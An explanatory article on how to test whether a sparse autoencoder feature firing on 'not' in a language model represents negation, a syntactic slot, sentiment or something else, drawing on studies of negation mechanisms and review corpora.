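# How to tell whether a sparse autoencoder feature that fires on "not" represents negation, a syntactic position or sentiment

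## What a feature is, and what negation and sentiment are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The SAE rebuilds each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of the SAE is a feature, and people usually name a feature after the text on which it is most active. A feature that is most active on "not" may represent negation, but it may also respond to the word alone, to the grammatical slot where "not" appears, or to the unhappy tone that often comes with it. The text on which it is most active looks much the same in every case.

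The method dates from the early 2020s. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, applied it to a tiny one-layer model. The researchers wanted something easier to interpret than single neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with up to about 34 million features. Anyone can now download SAEs for open models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) used public ones for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 to look for negation.

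### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers for that token, and every layer of the model then adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on the token's own vector. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final vector as a plain sum:

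$$h_{L+1} = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (A_i + M_i)$$

Here $E$ is the embedding, $A_i$ and $M_i$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers. An SAE usually works on the residual stream after one layer, so its features describe the sum up to that layer.

In these models, attention at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so an activation can't depend on later text. For example, the model's activations on "not" are identical in "He is not happy" and "He is not sad". A feature on "not" therefore can't depend on which adjective follows, and can at most reflect a prediction from the earlier context.

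Nguyen and colleagues' counts from 150 pairs of Vietnamese sentences fit this. The Vietnamese negator, "không", comes after the subject, and the two sentences in each pair are identical up to that point. One Gemma feature fired on "không" 150 times in the negated sentences and never in the affirmative ones. It also fired on "tôi" ("I"), 29 times in each set.

The model can therefore combine "not" with the word it negates only at a later token. Zhou and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Attention first carries information about "not" to "amphibian". Middle layers then bring a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce a word such as "mammal". Published negation features differ in where they fire. On "He is not happy with the price", Nguyen and colleagues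 show the Gemma feature firing on "not", a Llama feature on words after it, and a Qwen feature on both.

### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be the residual stream vector at one token. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. The encoder computes the feature's activation:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from all the activations, plus a constant vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$:

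$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers per token instead of thousands, and one feature had the encoder vector (0.8, 0.6, −0.4), the bias −0.5 and the decoder direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1.

- On "not", let $x$ = (2.0, 1.0, 0.5). The encoder gives 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the activation is 1.5. The feature contributes 1.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.9, 0, 1.2) to the rebuilt vector.
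- On "now", let $x$ = (0.5, 0.5, 1.0). The encoder gives 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.2. ReLU turns this into zero and the feature contributes nothing.

Training has to make the rebuilt vector accurate while keeping most features at zero. Templeton and colleagues minimised the sum of two penalties, averaged over many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

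The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In their SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of at least a million, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. No feature captures what the reconstruction misses, so someone who looks only at features may miss some of what a model does with "not".

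Newer SAEs often replace the plain ReLU, and *LangFIR* (2026) describes two common substitutes. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest activations at each token. A JumpReLU SAE sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. If the threshold in the example were 2, the feature would output zero on "not" as well, even though the model's activity there would be the same. A zero therefore shows only that the signal was too weak to pass the activation function, not that it was absent.

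### What makes a feature fire, and what it adds

A feature's encoder vector and decoder direction are separate sets of numbers with different functions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder as reading from the residual stream and the decoder as writing into it, and points out that either can have a clear meaning without the other. In the example, the two are nearly at right angles (their cosine is about 0.15). A large third number in $x$ lowers the feature's activation, but the feature adds to that number when it fires.

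In ordinary use the SAE is not attached to the model, so a feature does not itself write to the residual stream. Its decoder direction only describes a part of the residual stream that later layers use. The direction affects the model only when a researcher intervenes, either by ablation (removing the feature's contribution) or by steering (adding or subtracting its direction).

Labelling a feature can involve two claims, which Templeton and colleagues state separately: the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and changing the activation produces relevant behaviour. The first concerns the encoder and the second the decoder, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Most labels are supported only by evidence for the first, because people usually write them by summarising the texts with the highest activations. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse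 Autoencoders*, call this kind of explanation input-based. Output-based explanations list the words that the decoder direction makes more likely.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the gap in Gemma 2 between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. For each feature, they listed the 20 words its decoder direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how far the listed words rise in the model's predictions when the feature is strongly amplified on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Features rarely scored high on both. One feature that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of about 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, while amplifying it strongly made the model write "school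 school school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

The "primary" feature makes the model continue as if the word "primary" had just appeared in the text, but it does not make the model output the word. A feature that fires on "not" could behave in the same way, and an experimenter who looked only for more "not" in the output would wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing.

Liu and Deng report that encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned in the SAEs for Gemma 2. Even when the vectors align, a feature's label can be wrong, because the effect of a direction depends on how later layers use it, which can change with the context. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many contexts, compared the changes in the model's output, and found that few features pushed the output in a consistent direction.

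### Negation: cue, scope and affix

*Modality and Negation* (Morante and Sporleder, 2012) defines negation as a grammatical device that changes the truth value of a statement. The word, phrase or affix that expresses it is called the negation cue. Cues include "not", "never", "nobody", "without" and "no longer". In affixal negation, the cue is part of a word, as in "unhappy" or "motionless".

"Not" is one of many negation cues. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, worked with 214 cues in Wikipedia text: 167 affixal, 36 single words and 11 phrases. "Not" made up about 42% of their single-word examples. Spelling doesn't reliably identify affixal cues, since "atypical" and "attention" both start with "a" but only "atypical" contains the negative prefix. A tokenizer may also keep "unhappy" whole or split it, and "un-" gets its own token only if the word is split.

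The boundary of negation is a matter of convention. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) classes "deny", "lack" and "fail" as implicit negation, where the negative is part of the word's meaning rather than expressed by a separate operator. Tan and Blanco count "deny" and "forbid" as ordinary single-word negation cues. Anyone who says that a feature "represents negation" should say which of these words it ought to fire on.

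The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence whose meaning it negates. Morante and Blanco (2012), in *SEM 2012 Shared Task*, give the example "John had never said as much before", where the scope is everything except "never", including "John had", which comes before the cue. A left-to-right model has not reached "never" when it processes "John", so no feature can mark the whole scope. A feature can fire at most on the part after the cue, "said as much before".

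### Polarity, valence and composed sentiment

Writers use "polarity" to mean two things. Nguyen and colleagues use it for the difference between an affirmative and a negated clause, and Tan and Blanco use it for whether a sentence contains negation. In sentiment analysis, it means how favourable an opinion is, as when Morante and Blanco mention the "polarity of sentiments". A "negative polarity feature" could therefore represent either negation or unfavourable sentiment, which a labeller needs to tell apart. From here on, polarity means only whether a clause is affirmative or negated.

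Two more terms cover good and bad. Valence is how good or bad a single word is, taken by itself. Composed sentiment is how good or bad the whole phrase is once negation has done its work. Four short phrases are enough to separate all three properties:

| Phrase | Polarity | Valence of the adjective | Composed sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | affirmative | good | good |
| not happy | negated | good | bad |
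| sad | affirmative | bad | bad |
| not sad | negated | bad | good, or at least not bad |

Polarity is +1 for an affirmative phrase and −1 for a negated one, and valence is +1 for a good word and −1 for a bad one. To a first approximation, composed sentiment is polarity times valence, so "not sad" gives (−1) × (−1) = +1. Across the four combinations of polarity and valence, any two of the three properties agree exactly half the time, so none of them alone predicts another. Ordinary text doesn't contain the four combinations equally often, so the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead us about which property it represents.

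The multiplication gives only the sign of the sentiment. Petcu and colleagues call "happy" and "sad" polar antonyms, which are opposites with degrees in between, so someone who is not happy may just be bored. "Not sad" describes a less positive mood than "happy", and we should expect a feature for composed sentiment to reflect that difference.

Words such as "unhappy" fit the scheme badly. The word as a whole has bad valence and its prefix is a negation cue, but "He is unhappy" has the grammar of an affirmative clause. Nguyen and colleagues met this problem when they scored translations from Chinese with a rule that recognised only explicit markers such as "not". The rule rejected 49 translations of negated sentences, and in 44 of them the model had used a negative prefix or an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

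### Why the label matters

Suppose a company monitors customer messages with a feature labelled "negative sentiment" that actually detects the word "not". The monitor would flag "It was not a problem" and miss "The food was vile". The examples that activated the feature most strongly would not have revealed the mistake, because many of them were complaints that happened to contain "not".

Steering with a mislabeled feature can do more harm. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the direction of their Gemma feature while the model translated negated English sentences into Vietnamese, and 91% of the translations came out affirmative with the rest of their content intact. An operator who mistook that feature for negative sentiment and subtracted it to make the model more cheerful could turn "the wiring is not safe" into "the wiring is safe".

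## The possible readings, and why ordinary text confuses them

A feature that fires on "not" has six common explanations. It may detect the word itself, represent negation in general, mark a syntactic position, track negative sentiment, track a topic such as complaints, or encode a prediction about the next word. The feature would fire on "I am not happy with the room" under any of these explanations, and a list of top examples can easily consist of sentences like that.

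### Six readings

The simplest explanation is that the feature detects the word "not". Such a feature fires even where the word negates nothing, as in "The word not has three letters", and doesn't fire on "never" or "nobody". It may also miss "isn't" and a capitalised "Not", which are different tokens. Features labelled with more complicated concepts may also be detecting particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a test for this in features that seem to represent reasoning. The experimenter inserts three of a feature's most activating tokens into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature's average activation rises by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the feature counts as token-driven.

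A feature for negation in general should also fire on "never", "nobody" and "without", but it's less clear which other expressions it should fire on. Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues (2010), in *A Survey on the Role of Negation*, give examples in which an opinion turns unfavourable without any obvious negation word, such as "less practical" and "I fail to see why". Negation also comes in degrees. Brasoveanu, De Clercq and colleagues (2014) measured how negative a sentence is by how often it takes a positive tag ("did she?") rather than a negative one ("didn't she?"). Words such as "nobody" made a sentence more negative than words such as "few" did, and negative words had a stronger effect as subjects than as direct objects. So a feature that fires strongly on "nobody" and weakly on "few" could still be a good representation of negation.

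The syntactic reading has several versions. In one, the feature marks the slot between an auxiliary verb and the rest of the predicate, filled by "not" in "is not ready" and by "now" in "is now ready". In another, it marks a construction such as "not X but Y" or "not only X". These constructions are common. In a large collection of online product reviews, the linguist Christopher Potts counted 1,771 cases of "not only", compared with 2,723 of "not very" (*Dependency parses for NLU*, lecture slides, 2012). A reviewer who calls a phone "not only cheap but reliable" is saying that it is cheap, so a feature that fires both here and on "not cheap" responds to something other than denial.

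A third version concerns the word "any". "I didn't see any staff" is good English and "I saw any staff" is not. The linguist Michael Israel describes words of this kind, called polarity items, as ones that occur only in sentences of one polarity without expressing negation themselves. However, "any" also appears in questions and after "if", where nobody denies anything. Part of the usual explanation is a property called downward monotonicity, which Potts's slides define for an operator $\delta$ as follows:

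$$\text{if } A \subseteq B, \text{ then } \delta(B) \subseteq \delta(A)$$

For whole sentences, $\subseteq$ means "entails". Swedish students are a subset of students, and "No student smoked" entails "No Swedish student smoked", so "no" is downward monotone. "A student smoked" doesn't entail "A Swedish student smoked", so "a" is not. "Few" is also downward monotone, as is "every" for the noun that follows it. A feature for downward monotone contexts would fire on nearly every negated sentence, and someone who tested it only on sentences with and without "not" would mistake it for a negation feature.

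On the sentiment reading, the feature tracks something unfavourable, either the valence of a word or the composed sentiment of a phrase. At "not", such a feature can reflect only the earlier words and what they make likely, or "not" itself if the model treats it as a mildly unfavourable word. For example, "The service was slow and the room was not" already reads like a complaint.

A topic feature tracks the kind of text, such as complaints, prohibitions ("do not touch") or refusals ("I cannot help with that"). Topic and sentiment overlap but differ. "Thank you for settling my complaint so quickly" is about a complaint but is friendly, and an account of a funeral may be very sad without containing a complaint. We expect a topic feature to stay active over many tokens, and it may just peak on "not".

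Lastly, the feature may help predict the next token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies "next-token neurons", single units inside a model that each predict one particular token. A feature on "not" could similarly make "sure" more likely. Negation also changes a model's predictions in more complex ways. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model suppresses the negated concept or constructs a representation of the whole negated phrase and predicts from that. They found that it does both, and that construction plays the larger part. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces suppression to attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Heads that support the original answer in an affirmative prompt attend less to the answer tokens once the prompt is negated. A feature involved in these processes could be active after "not"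 because the model is computing a replacement answer.

### What each reading predicts

Eight sentences are enough to give each reading a different pattern. In the table, "slot" means the position between an auxiliary and the rest of the predicate, "sentiment" means unfavourable composed sentiment, "topic" means complaints, and "next word" means a prediction of "sure". The sentiment and topic columns refer to the end of the sentence, where the model has seen every word. The other columns refer to the token that should trigger the feature, or to the words after it.

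| Sentence | Word | Negation | Slot | Sentiment | Topic | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am not happy with the room. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I am not worried about the room. | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| The word not has three letters. | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Nobody was hurt. | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| I am now happy with the room. | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
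| The funeral was heartbreaking. | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Thank you for settling my complaint so quickly. | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Make sure the room is ready. | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The sentence about being unhappy with the room doesn't help distinguish the readings, although it is the most typical of the eight examples. For each of the last six, only one reading predicts that the feature will fire.

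The first two sentences differ only after "not", so only later tokens can separate composed sentiment from the other readings. Unlike a feature for composed sentiment, a feature for bad valence would fire on "worried" and "hurt" but not on "happy" in the first sentence. "Call me if you need any towels" is a suitable extra sentence for testing the "any" version of the syntactic reading, since it contains neither "not" nor an adverb after an auxiliary.

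A real test needs more than one sentence per row, because the sentences differ in many ways at once. A feature that fires on "Nobody was hurt" could be responding to "hurt". Pairs that differ by a single word avoid this problem. Nguyen and colleagues selected their features with such pairs, for example "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". But adding "not" introduces the word, the negation and the filled slot together, so a feature that fires only on the second sentence could be responding to any of the three. A control sentence with "now" or "also" in place of "not" tests whether filling the slot is enough to make the feature fire.

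### Readings that can hold together

Some of these readings are compatible. The next-word reading concerns what the feature adds, and the other five concern what makes it fire. A feature can therefore detect "not" and also promote "sure", and a complete label would mention both.

Other readings are nested. A feature for negation in general and a feature for the word "not" would both fire when "not" is used to negate, so more examples of that use can't distinguish them. The two readings differ only in their predictions for other negation cues and for uses of "not" that deny nothing.

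A feature can also respond to a combination. Suppose its activation is 6 on "not" in complaints, 4 on "not" in recipes and 0 everywhere else. It detects the word, and its strength depends on the topic or the sentiment. "Negative sentiment" would be a bad label because the feature misses every complaint without "not", but "the word not" omits the difference in strength. I'd suggest a label like "'not', stronger in complaints".

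Negation and composed sentiment can't both be the whole explanation. "Nobody was hurt" should activate a pure negation feature but not a pure sentiment feature, and "The funeral was heartbreaking" should do the opposite. If the feature fires on both, it represents either a mixture of negation and sentiment or something else that the two sentences share.

### Negation in ordinary text leans negative

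People don't negate good and bad things equally often, so reading a few dozen examples of a feature may not show a labeller whether sentiment makes any difference. *On being negative* (Taboada, Trnavac and Goddard, 2017) summarises research which found that affirmative clauses are about ten times as frequent as negated ones across many kinds of text. People tend to use negation for particular reasons.

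The literal meaning of "not" only reverses a truth value, so the word should be as suited to good news as to bad. But *On the negativity of negation* (Potts, 2010) found that negation is "persistently negative in the pragmatic sense", meaning in what people convey by using it. The evidence comes from large collections of informal text that include information about their context. Potts proposes that negation has this effect because negative sentences relate in a particular way to the questions under discussion. For example, "The room was not clean" is worth writing because a guest would normally expect a clean room. Polarity items change the strength of the effect. Some, such as "at all", make a negated sentence more emphatic, and others soften it.

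Potts's slides include figures for four adjectives in IMDB film reviews. The table below gives the slope of each word's frequency against the reviewer's rating, at the middle of the rating scale. A positive slope means the word is more common in favourable reviews.

| Word | Slope when not negated | Slope when negated |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| bad | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| excellent | 0.22 | 0.15 |
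| terrible | −0.28 | −0.25 |

Only the slope for "good" changes sign under negation, and its slope without negation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If negation simply reversed a word's sentiment, and ratings followed the result, every slope would change sign. Instead, "bad" and "terrible" remain signs of a poor review even when negated. This matters for labelling because phrases like "not bad" are the natural place to look for negation without bad sentiment, but in these reviews they too come disproportionately from unhappy people.

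The way scope was measured may be a weakness here. The slides describe a simple method that marks every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark as negated. In "I did not expect such an excellent film", it marks "excellent" even though the writer thinks the film is excellent. Errors like this would pull the negated slopes towards the ordinary ones. Still, Taboada and colleagues describe an asymmetry in the same direction, in which a negated positive word is negative but a negated negative word is usually neutral. They also report Potts's later finding that "good" is frequent in mildly positive film reviews, while "not good" is frequent in very negative reviews rather than the mildly negative ones we might expect.

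Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, studied the pattern in ten sets of English reviews: Yelp restaurants, IMDB films, short film-review snippets, TripAdvisor hotels, peer reviews of scientific papers and five categories of Amazon products. They split each set into positive and negative reviews by rating, leaving out middling ones, and sampled 5,000 of each kind from most sets. They counted negations with a word list that includes "not", "never" and "without", and checked the result with a grammatical parser.

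Negative reviews had more negations per sentence than positive reviews in all ten sets, and almost twice as many in the Yelp, TripAdvisor and peer-review sets. The difference remained when negations were counted per word, so sentence length doesn't fully explain it.

To see what the negated sentences expressed, Aithal and Tan trained BERT, an earlier kind of language model, to tell positive from negative reviews. They did this for eight of the ten sets, and the classifiers were right on 94% to 98% of held-out reviews. Applied to single sentences, they gave these averages:

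| Sentences | Share that the classifiers labelled negative |
|---|---|
| All sentences in negative reviews | 73.1% |
| Sentences with negation in negative reviews | 88.6% |
| Sentences with negation in positive reviews | 44.7% |

Even in a positive review, a sentence with negation was labelled negative almost half the time. The labels came from classifiers, not people, and the classifiers were trained on whole reviews. Aithal and Tan acknowledge that single sentences are a different kind of input. A more important problem for our purposes is that negation and low ratings go together in the training reviews, so the classifiers may have learned to count "not" as evidence of bad sentiment. If so, they treat negation as negative sentiment, which is the confusion a labeller is trying to remove, and the 88.6% is too high. The counts of negation are more reliable because they don't depend on the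 classifiers.

We can use these figures to estimate what share of the sentences that activate a pure negation detector would have negative sentiment. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of sentences from positive and negative reviews, and negation is twice as common in the sentences from negative reviews. Then about (2 × 88.6% + 44.7%) / 3 = 74% of the negated sentences have negative sentiment. In a random sample of 20 sentences on which the detector fires, about 15 would have negative sentiment. Someone who read them could reasonably label the feature "negative sentiment" or "complaints", although it represents neither.

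The sentiment of the words after "not" is skewed too. In negative reviews, Aithal and Tan found that a negation directly before a positive word was more common than any other pairing of negation with a positive or negative word. In negative peer reviews, it was about 20 times as common as a negation before a negative word. "Sure" was among the most frequent positive words after a negation in restaurant, film and peer reviews, and "clear" and "convincing" were frequent in peer reviews. A feature that predicts a positive word would therefore often fire on "not" in negative text. But only 14.2% of negations in negative reviews were immediately followed by a positive or negative word, and a sentence such as "I will not return" is unfavourable without containing one.

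Looking at a different collection of text may change what a feature appears to represent without settling what it does represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) searched several datasets for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the final layer of the same BERT model. In one dataset, the neuron appeared to represent song titles. In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples had nothing to do with song titles, and a collection of books suggested a third interpretation.

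A detector for "not" could easily produce the same illusion. Its examples from hotel reviews would look like complaints, those from a safety manual like prohibitions, and those from a chatbot's transcripts like refusals. Mixed collections help somewhat. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that the illusion is less likely, though still possible, for its next-token neurons because each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection. Variety can rule out a label such as "hotel complaints", but it can't separate negation from unfavourable sentiment if the two go together in every part, as they did in all ten of Aithal and Tan's sets.

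### How a word detector gets a sentiment score

Labellers often supplement examples with a score for how well a feature separates positive from negative text. A common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the feature activates more strongly on a randomly chosen negative text than on a randomly chosen positive one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

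Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that "not" occurs in 20% of the sentences in negative reviews and in 10% of those in positive reviews. The feature is a pure word detector, with activation 1 if a sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. Take one sentence from each kind of review:

- The negative sentence has the higher activation if it contains "not" and the positive one doesn't. The probability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
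- The two tie if both contain "not" or neither does. The probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

The AUC is 0.18 + 0.74 / 2 = 0.55, a weak but real signal. With 5,000 sentences of each kind, a difference of ten percentage points is about 14 times its standard error, so any significance test would show that the feature is related to sentiment, in the sense that the word "not" is.

The signal grows if we score whole reviews. Suppose that each review has ten sentences, that "not" occurs in each independently, and that the score is the feature's maximum activation over the review. A negative review contains at least one "not" with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893, and a positive review with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651. For a score that is always 0 or 1, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these probabilities:

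$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.893 - 0.651}{2} \approx 0.62$$

The way of combining sentences matters a lot. If we add up the activations instead of taking the maximum, the score becomes the number of sentences that contain "not", which holds more information:

| Sentences per review | AUC with the maximum | AUC with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

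The maximum becomes less useful in long reviews because nearly all of them contain "not". The sum keeps improving and reaches 0.81 at 20 sentences. The detector is still the one that scored 0.55 and encodes nothing about sentiment, but many people would accept 0.81 as evidence of a sentiment feature. The exact values would differ in real reviews because their sentences aren't independent.

The effect disappears if we compare only sentences that contain "not", or only sentences that don't. The detector's activation is 1 on every sentence in the first group and 0 on every sentence in the second, so every comparison within a group is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5. A feature that represents composed sentiment would still separate good from bad within both groups, as long as we read its activation after the adjective. A crossed design extends this comparison to every combination of polarity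 and valence.

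## Choosing the layer and the token to test

A model reads from left to right, so an activation can reflect only the token where we read it and the tokens before it. The model also needs several layers to combine "not" with the word it negates, and an SAE usually covers only one layer. A labeller who tests the wrong token or layer may find only a detector for the word "not" and assume that the model has no better representation of negation, or may find nothing at all.

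### How "not" reaches the negated word

Zhou and colleagues traced negation through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Mistral 7B. They put each of 162 questions into four wordings, which gave 648 pairs of prompts that differ by one word. "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should continue with a word like "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with a word like "dog". "Indeed" takes the place of "not", so it acts as a filler control, like "now" in the earlier examples.

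To find out by which layer information about "not" reaches the negated word, one experiment took the residual stream at the last token of "amphibian", compressed it to two numbers, and fitted a line between the affirmative and the negated prompts. By layer 4, the line separated new prompts almost perfectly.

This result shows that the vector at "amphibian" carries a trace of "not", but it doesn't show that the vector represents negation, because ordinary words leave traces on their neighbours too. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict whether a sentence contained "not" from the vector of one randomly chosen token. They used BERT and RoBERTa, older models in which each token can also draw on later ones. With the larger RoBERTa model, the classifier for "not" was right 76.6% of the time,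 and classifiers for "house", "often", "big" and "wrote" were right 75.2% to 81.2% of the time.

Kletz and colleagues also compared tokens at the same distance from "not". The RoBERTa classifier did 2.6 percentage points better on tokens inside the scope of "not" than on tokens outside it. Being in the same clause made a larger difference than that for three of the four ordinary words, so the gap for "not" may come from the model representing clauses rather than scope.

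A feature that fires on "amphibian" after "not" could encode only the previous word. If a label such as "negated word" is right, the feature should also fire after "never" but not after "indeed".

### What the middle layers do with it

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the layers that bring negation to the last token of the prompt. They blocked that token's attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time, so that it could attend only to itself and to a start marker that carries no information about the sentence. In Llama, accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply when they blocked attention around layer 14. Replacing the attention outputs with those from the "indeed" prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

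They then examined what attention adds at the last token in layers 10 to 18. For each layer, they listed the ten words the addition most favours and asked another language model whether any fitted the negated phrase. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer favoured a fitting word, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They took this as evidence that the model constructs a representation of the whole phrase. There is also evidence of suppression, because in more than 30% of the examples the most disfavoured words were related to the negated concept itself, such as "Europeans" where the prompt negated "Europe".

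The rule behind the 80% figure is generous, because an example counts if any one of 90 words fits (ten from each of nine layers). The comparison with suppression isn't quite even either, because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "Asia". A natural baseline would be to apply the same procedure to the lists from the "indeed" prompts and count how often words for "not Y" appear.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for SAE features in Llama that turn the negation into an answer. They used SAEs trained on the outputs of MLPs, mostly between layers 17 and 25, and ranked features by how much more each one favoured the correct negated answer when the prompt contained "not". They checked about 50 features for each of about 20 prompts. In 8 of the prompts, they found a total of 13 features that promote a suitable alternative. In the other prompts, the features had no clear meaning or the SAE's reconstruction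 error accounted for the whole effect.

These 13 features don't look like negation features. In a prompt that asked for operating systems that are not open source, one of them promoted "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". We expect it to fire in plenty of text about Windows that contains no negation. Someone who saw it only in negated prompts might label it "not open source", when it represents Windows, which happens to fit that description.

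### Suppressing one answer and promoting a favourite

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* gives a different account, based mainly on Gemma 3 12B. Its prompts come in pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The researchers traced the mechanism only in cases where the model switched to an appropriate alternative, such as "Paris".

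They took the information that attention carries from one group of tokens to another, replaced it with the same information from the paired prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved. Suppose that "Paris" leads "Madrid" by 4 units of log-probability in the negated prompt and trails it by 6 in the original. The full distance is 10. If a replacement reduces the lead from 4 to 1.8, it has moved the preference 22% of the way. These were the largest effects for four routes:

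| Route | Layers | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" straight to the last token | not stated | 1.3% |
| From "not" to the words for the kind of answer ("the capital of") | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| From those words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6% |

Each shift comes from a separate experiment, so they don't add up to a total. Still, the direct route from "not" to the last token has little effect. Negation first changes the vectors at the words in between, and the last token then gets the information from those vectors.

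Once information about the negation reaches the last token, it has much the same form across prompts. The researchers subtracted the last token's vector in the original prompt from its vector in the negated prompt, and averaged these differences over many pairs. At layer 22, the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean, although the answers varied widely. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. Subtracting it from the last token's vector restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, with the strongest effect around layer 25.

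The result was much weaker in some other models. The table shows how often each model gave its original answer to the negated question, before and after the researchers removed the direction at one fixed layer.

| Model | Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% |

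Layer 24 is a poor choice for Llama, so the last row is weak evidence that Llama has no shared negation direction. When the researchers tried every layer, the effect on Llama's preferences was largest at layer 13, close to the layers that Zhou and colleagues had found important. In a later experiment on factual questions, removing the direction at layer 14 moved Llama's preference 21.0% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 32.3% for Gemma 3 12B at layer 24. So the direction has an effect in Llama too, though a smaller one, and a test at layer 24 alone would have missed it.

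Three changes occur in Gemma 3 12B once the signal has reached the last token. Besides the suppression by attention heads, other heads strengthen the general expectation of a city, and certain MLP neurons promote particular cities. When the researchers reset 256 of these neurons to their values from the original prompt, the preference moved 24.7% of the way back, compared with 0.1% for randomly chosen neurons.

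The neurons tended to promote similar candidates whatever the original answer was. The model seems to have a default for each kind of answer, which it can promote even when the question rules it out. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the effect was again mainly to suppress the original answer, whose log-probability fell by 8.26, while that of the alternative also fell, by 1.06.

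### How far the two accounts agree

In both accounts, negation passes through the words after "not" and affects the last token in the middle layers. Both also find that the model suppresses the original answer and promotes something else, but they disagree about what it promotes. Zhou and colleagues describe a representation built from the negated phrase, while the later study describes a default answer that the model favours.

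I think the prompts explain a good part of this. "An animal that is not an amphibian" rules out a whole class, so the model has to use the meaning of "amphibian" to answer correctly. "What is not the capital of Spain?" rules out only one city, so a model that always answers "Paris" will be right unless the question is about France.

Zhou and colleagues found that the model promotes "America" when the prompt contains "not in Asia". This could be evidence that the model constructs a representation of "not in Asia", but it would also fit a model that promotes "America" by default whenever a prompt negates a continent. A prompt with "not in America" would help to tell these apart, because a model with that default would still promote "America".

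The models also differ. Zhou and colleagues used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, while the later study used instruction-tuned ones. The closest overlap is Llama 3.1 8B, which one study used in its base form and the other in its tuned form. Running both sets of prompts through one model with the same measurements would show how much of the disagreement remains.

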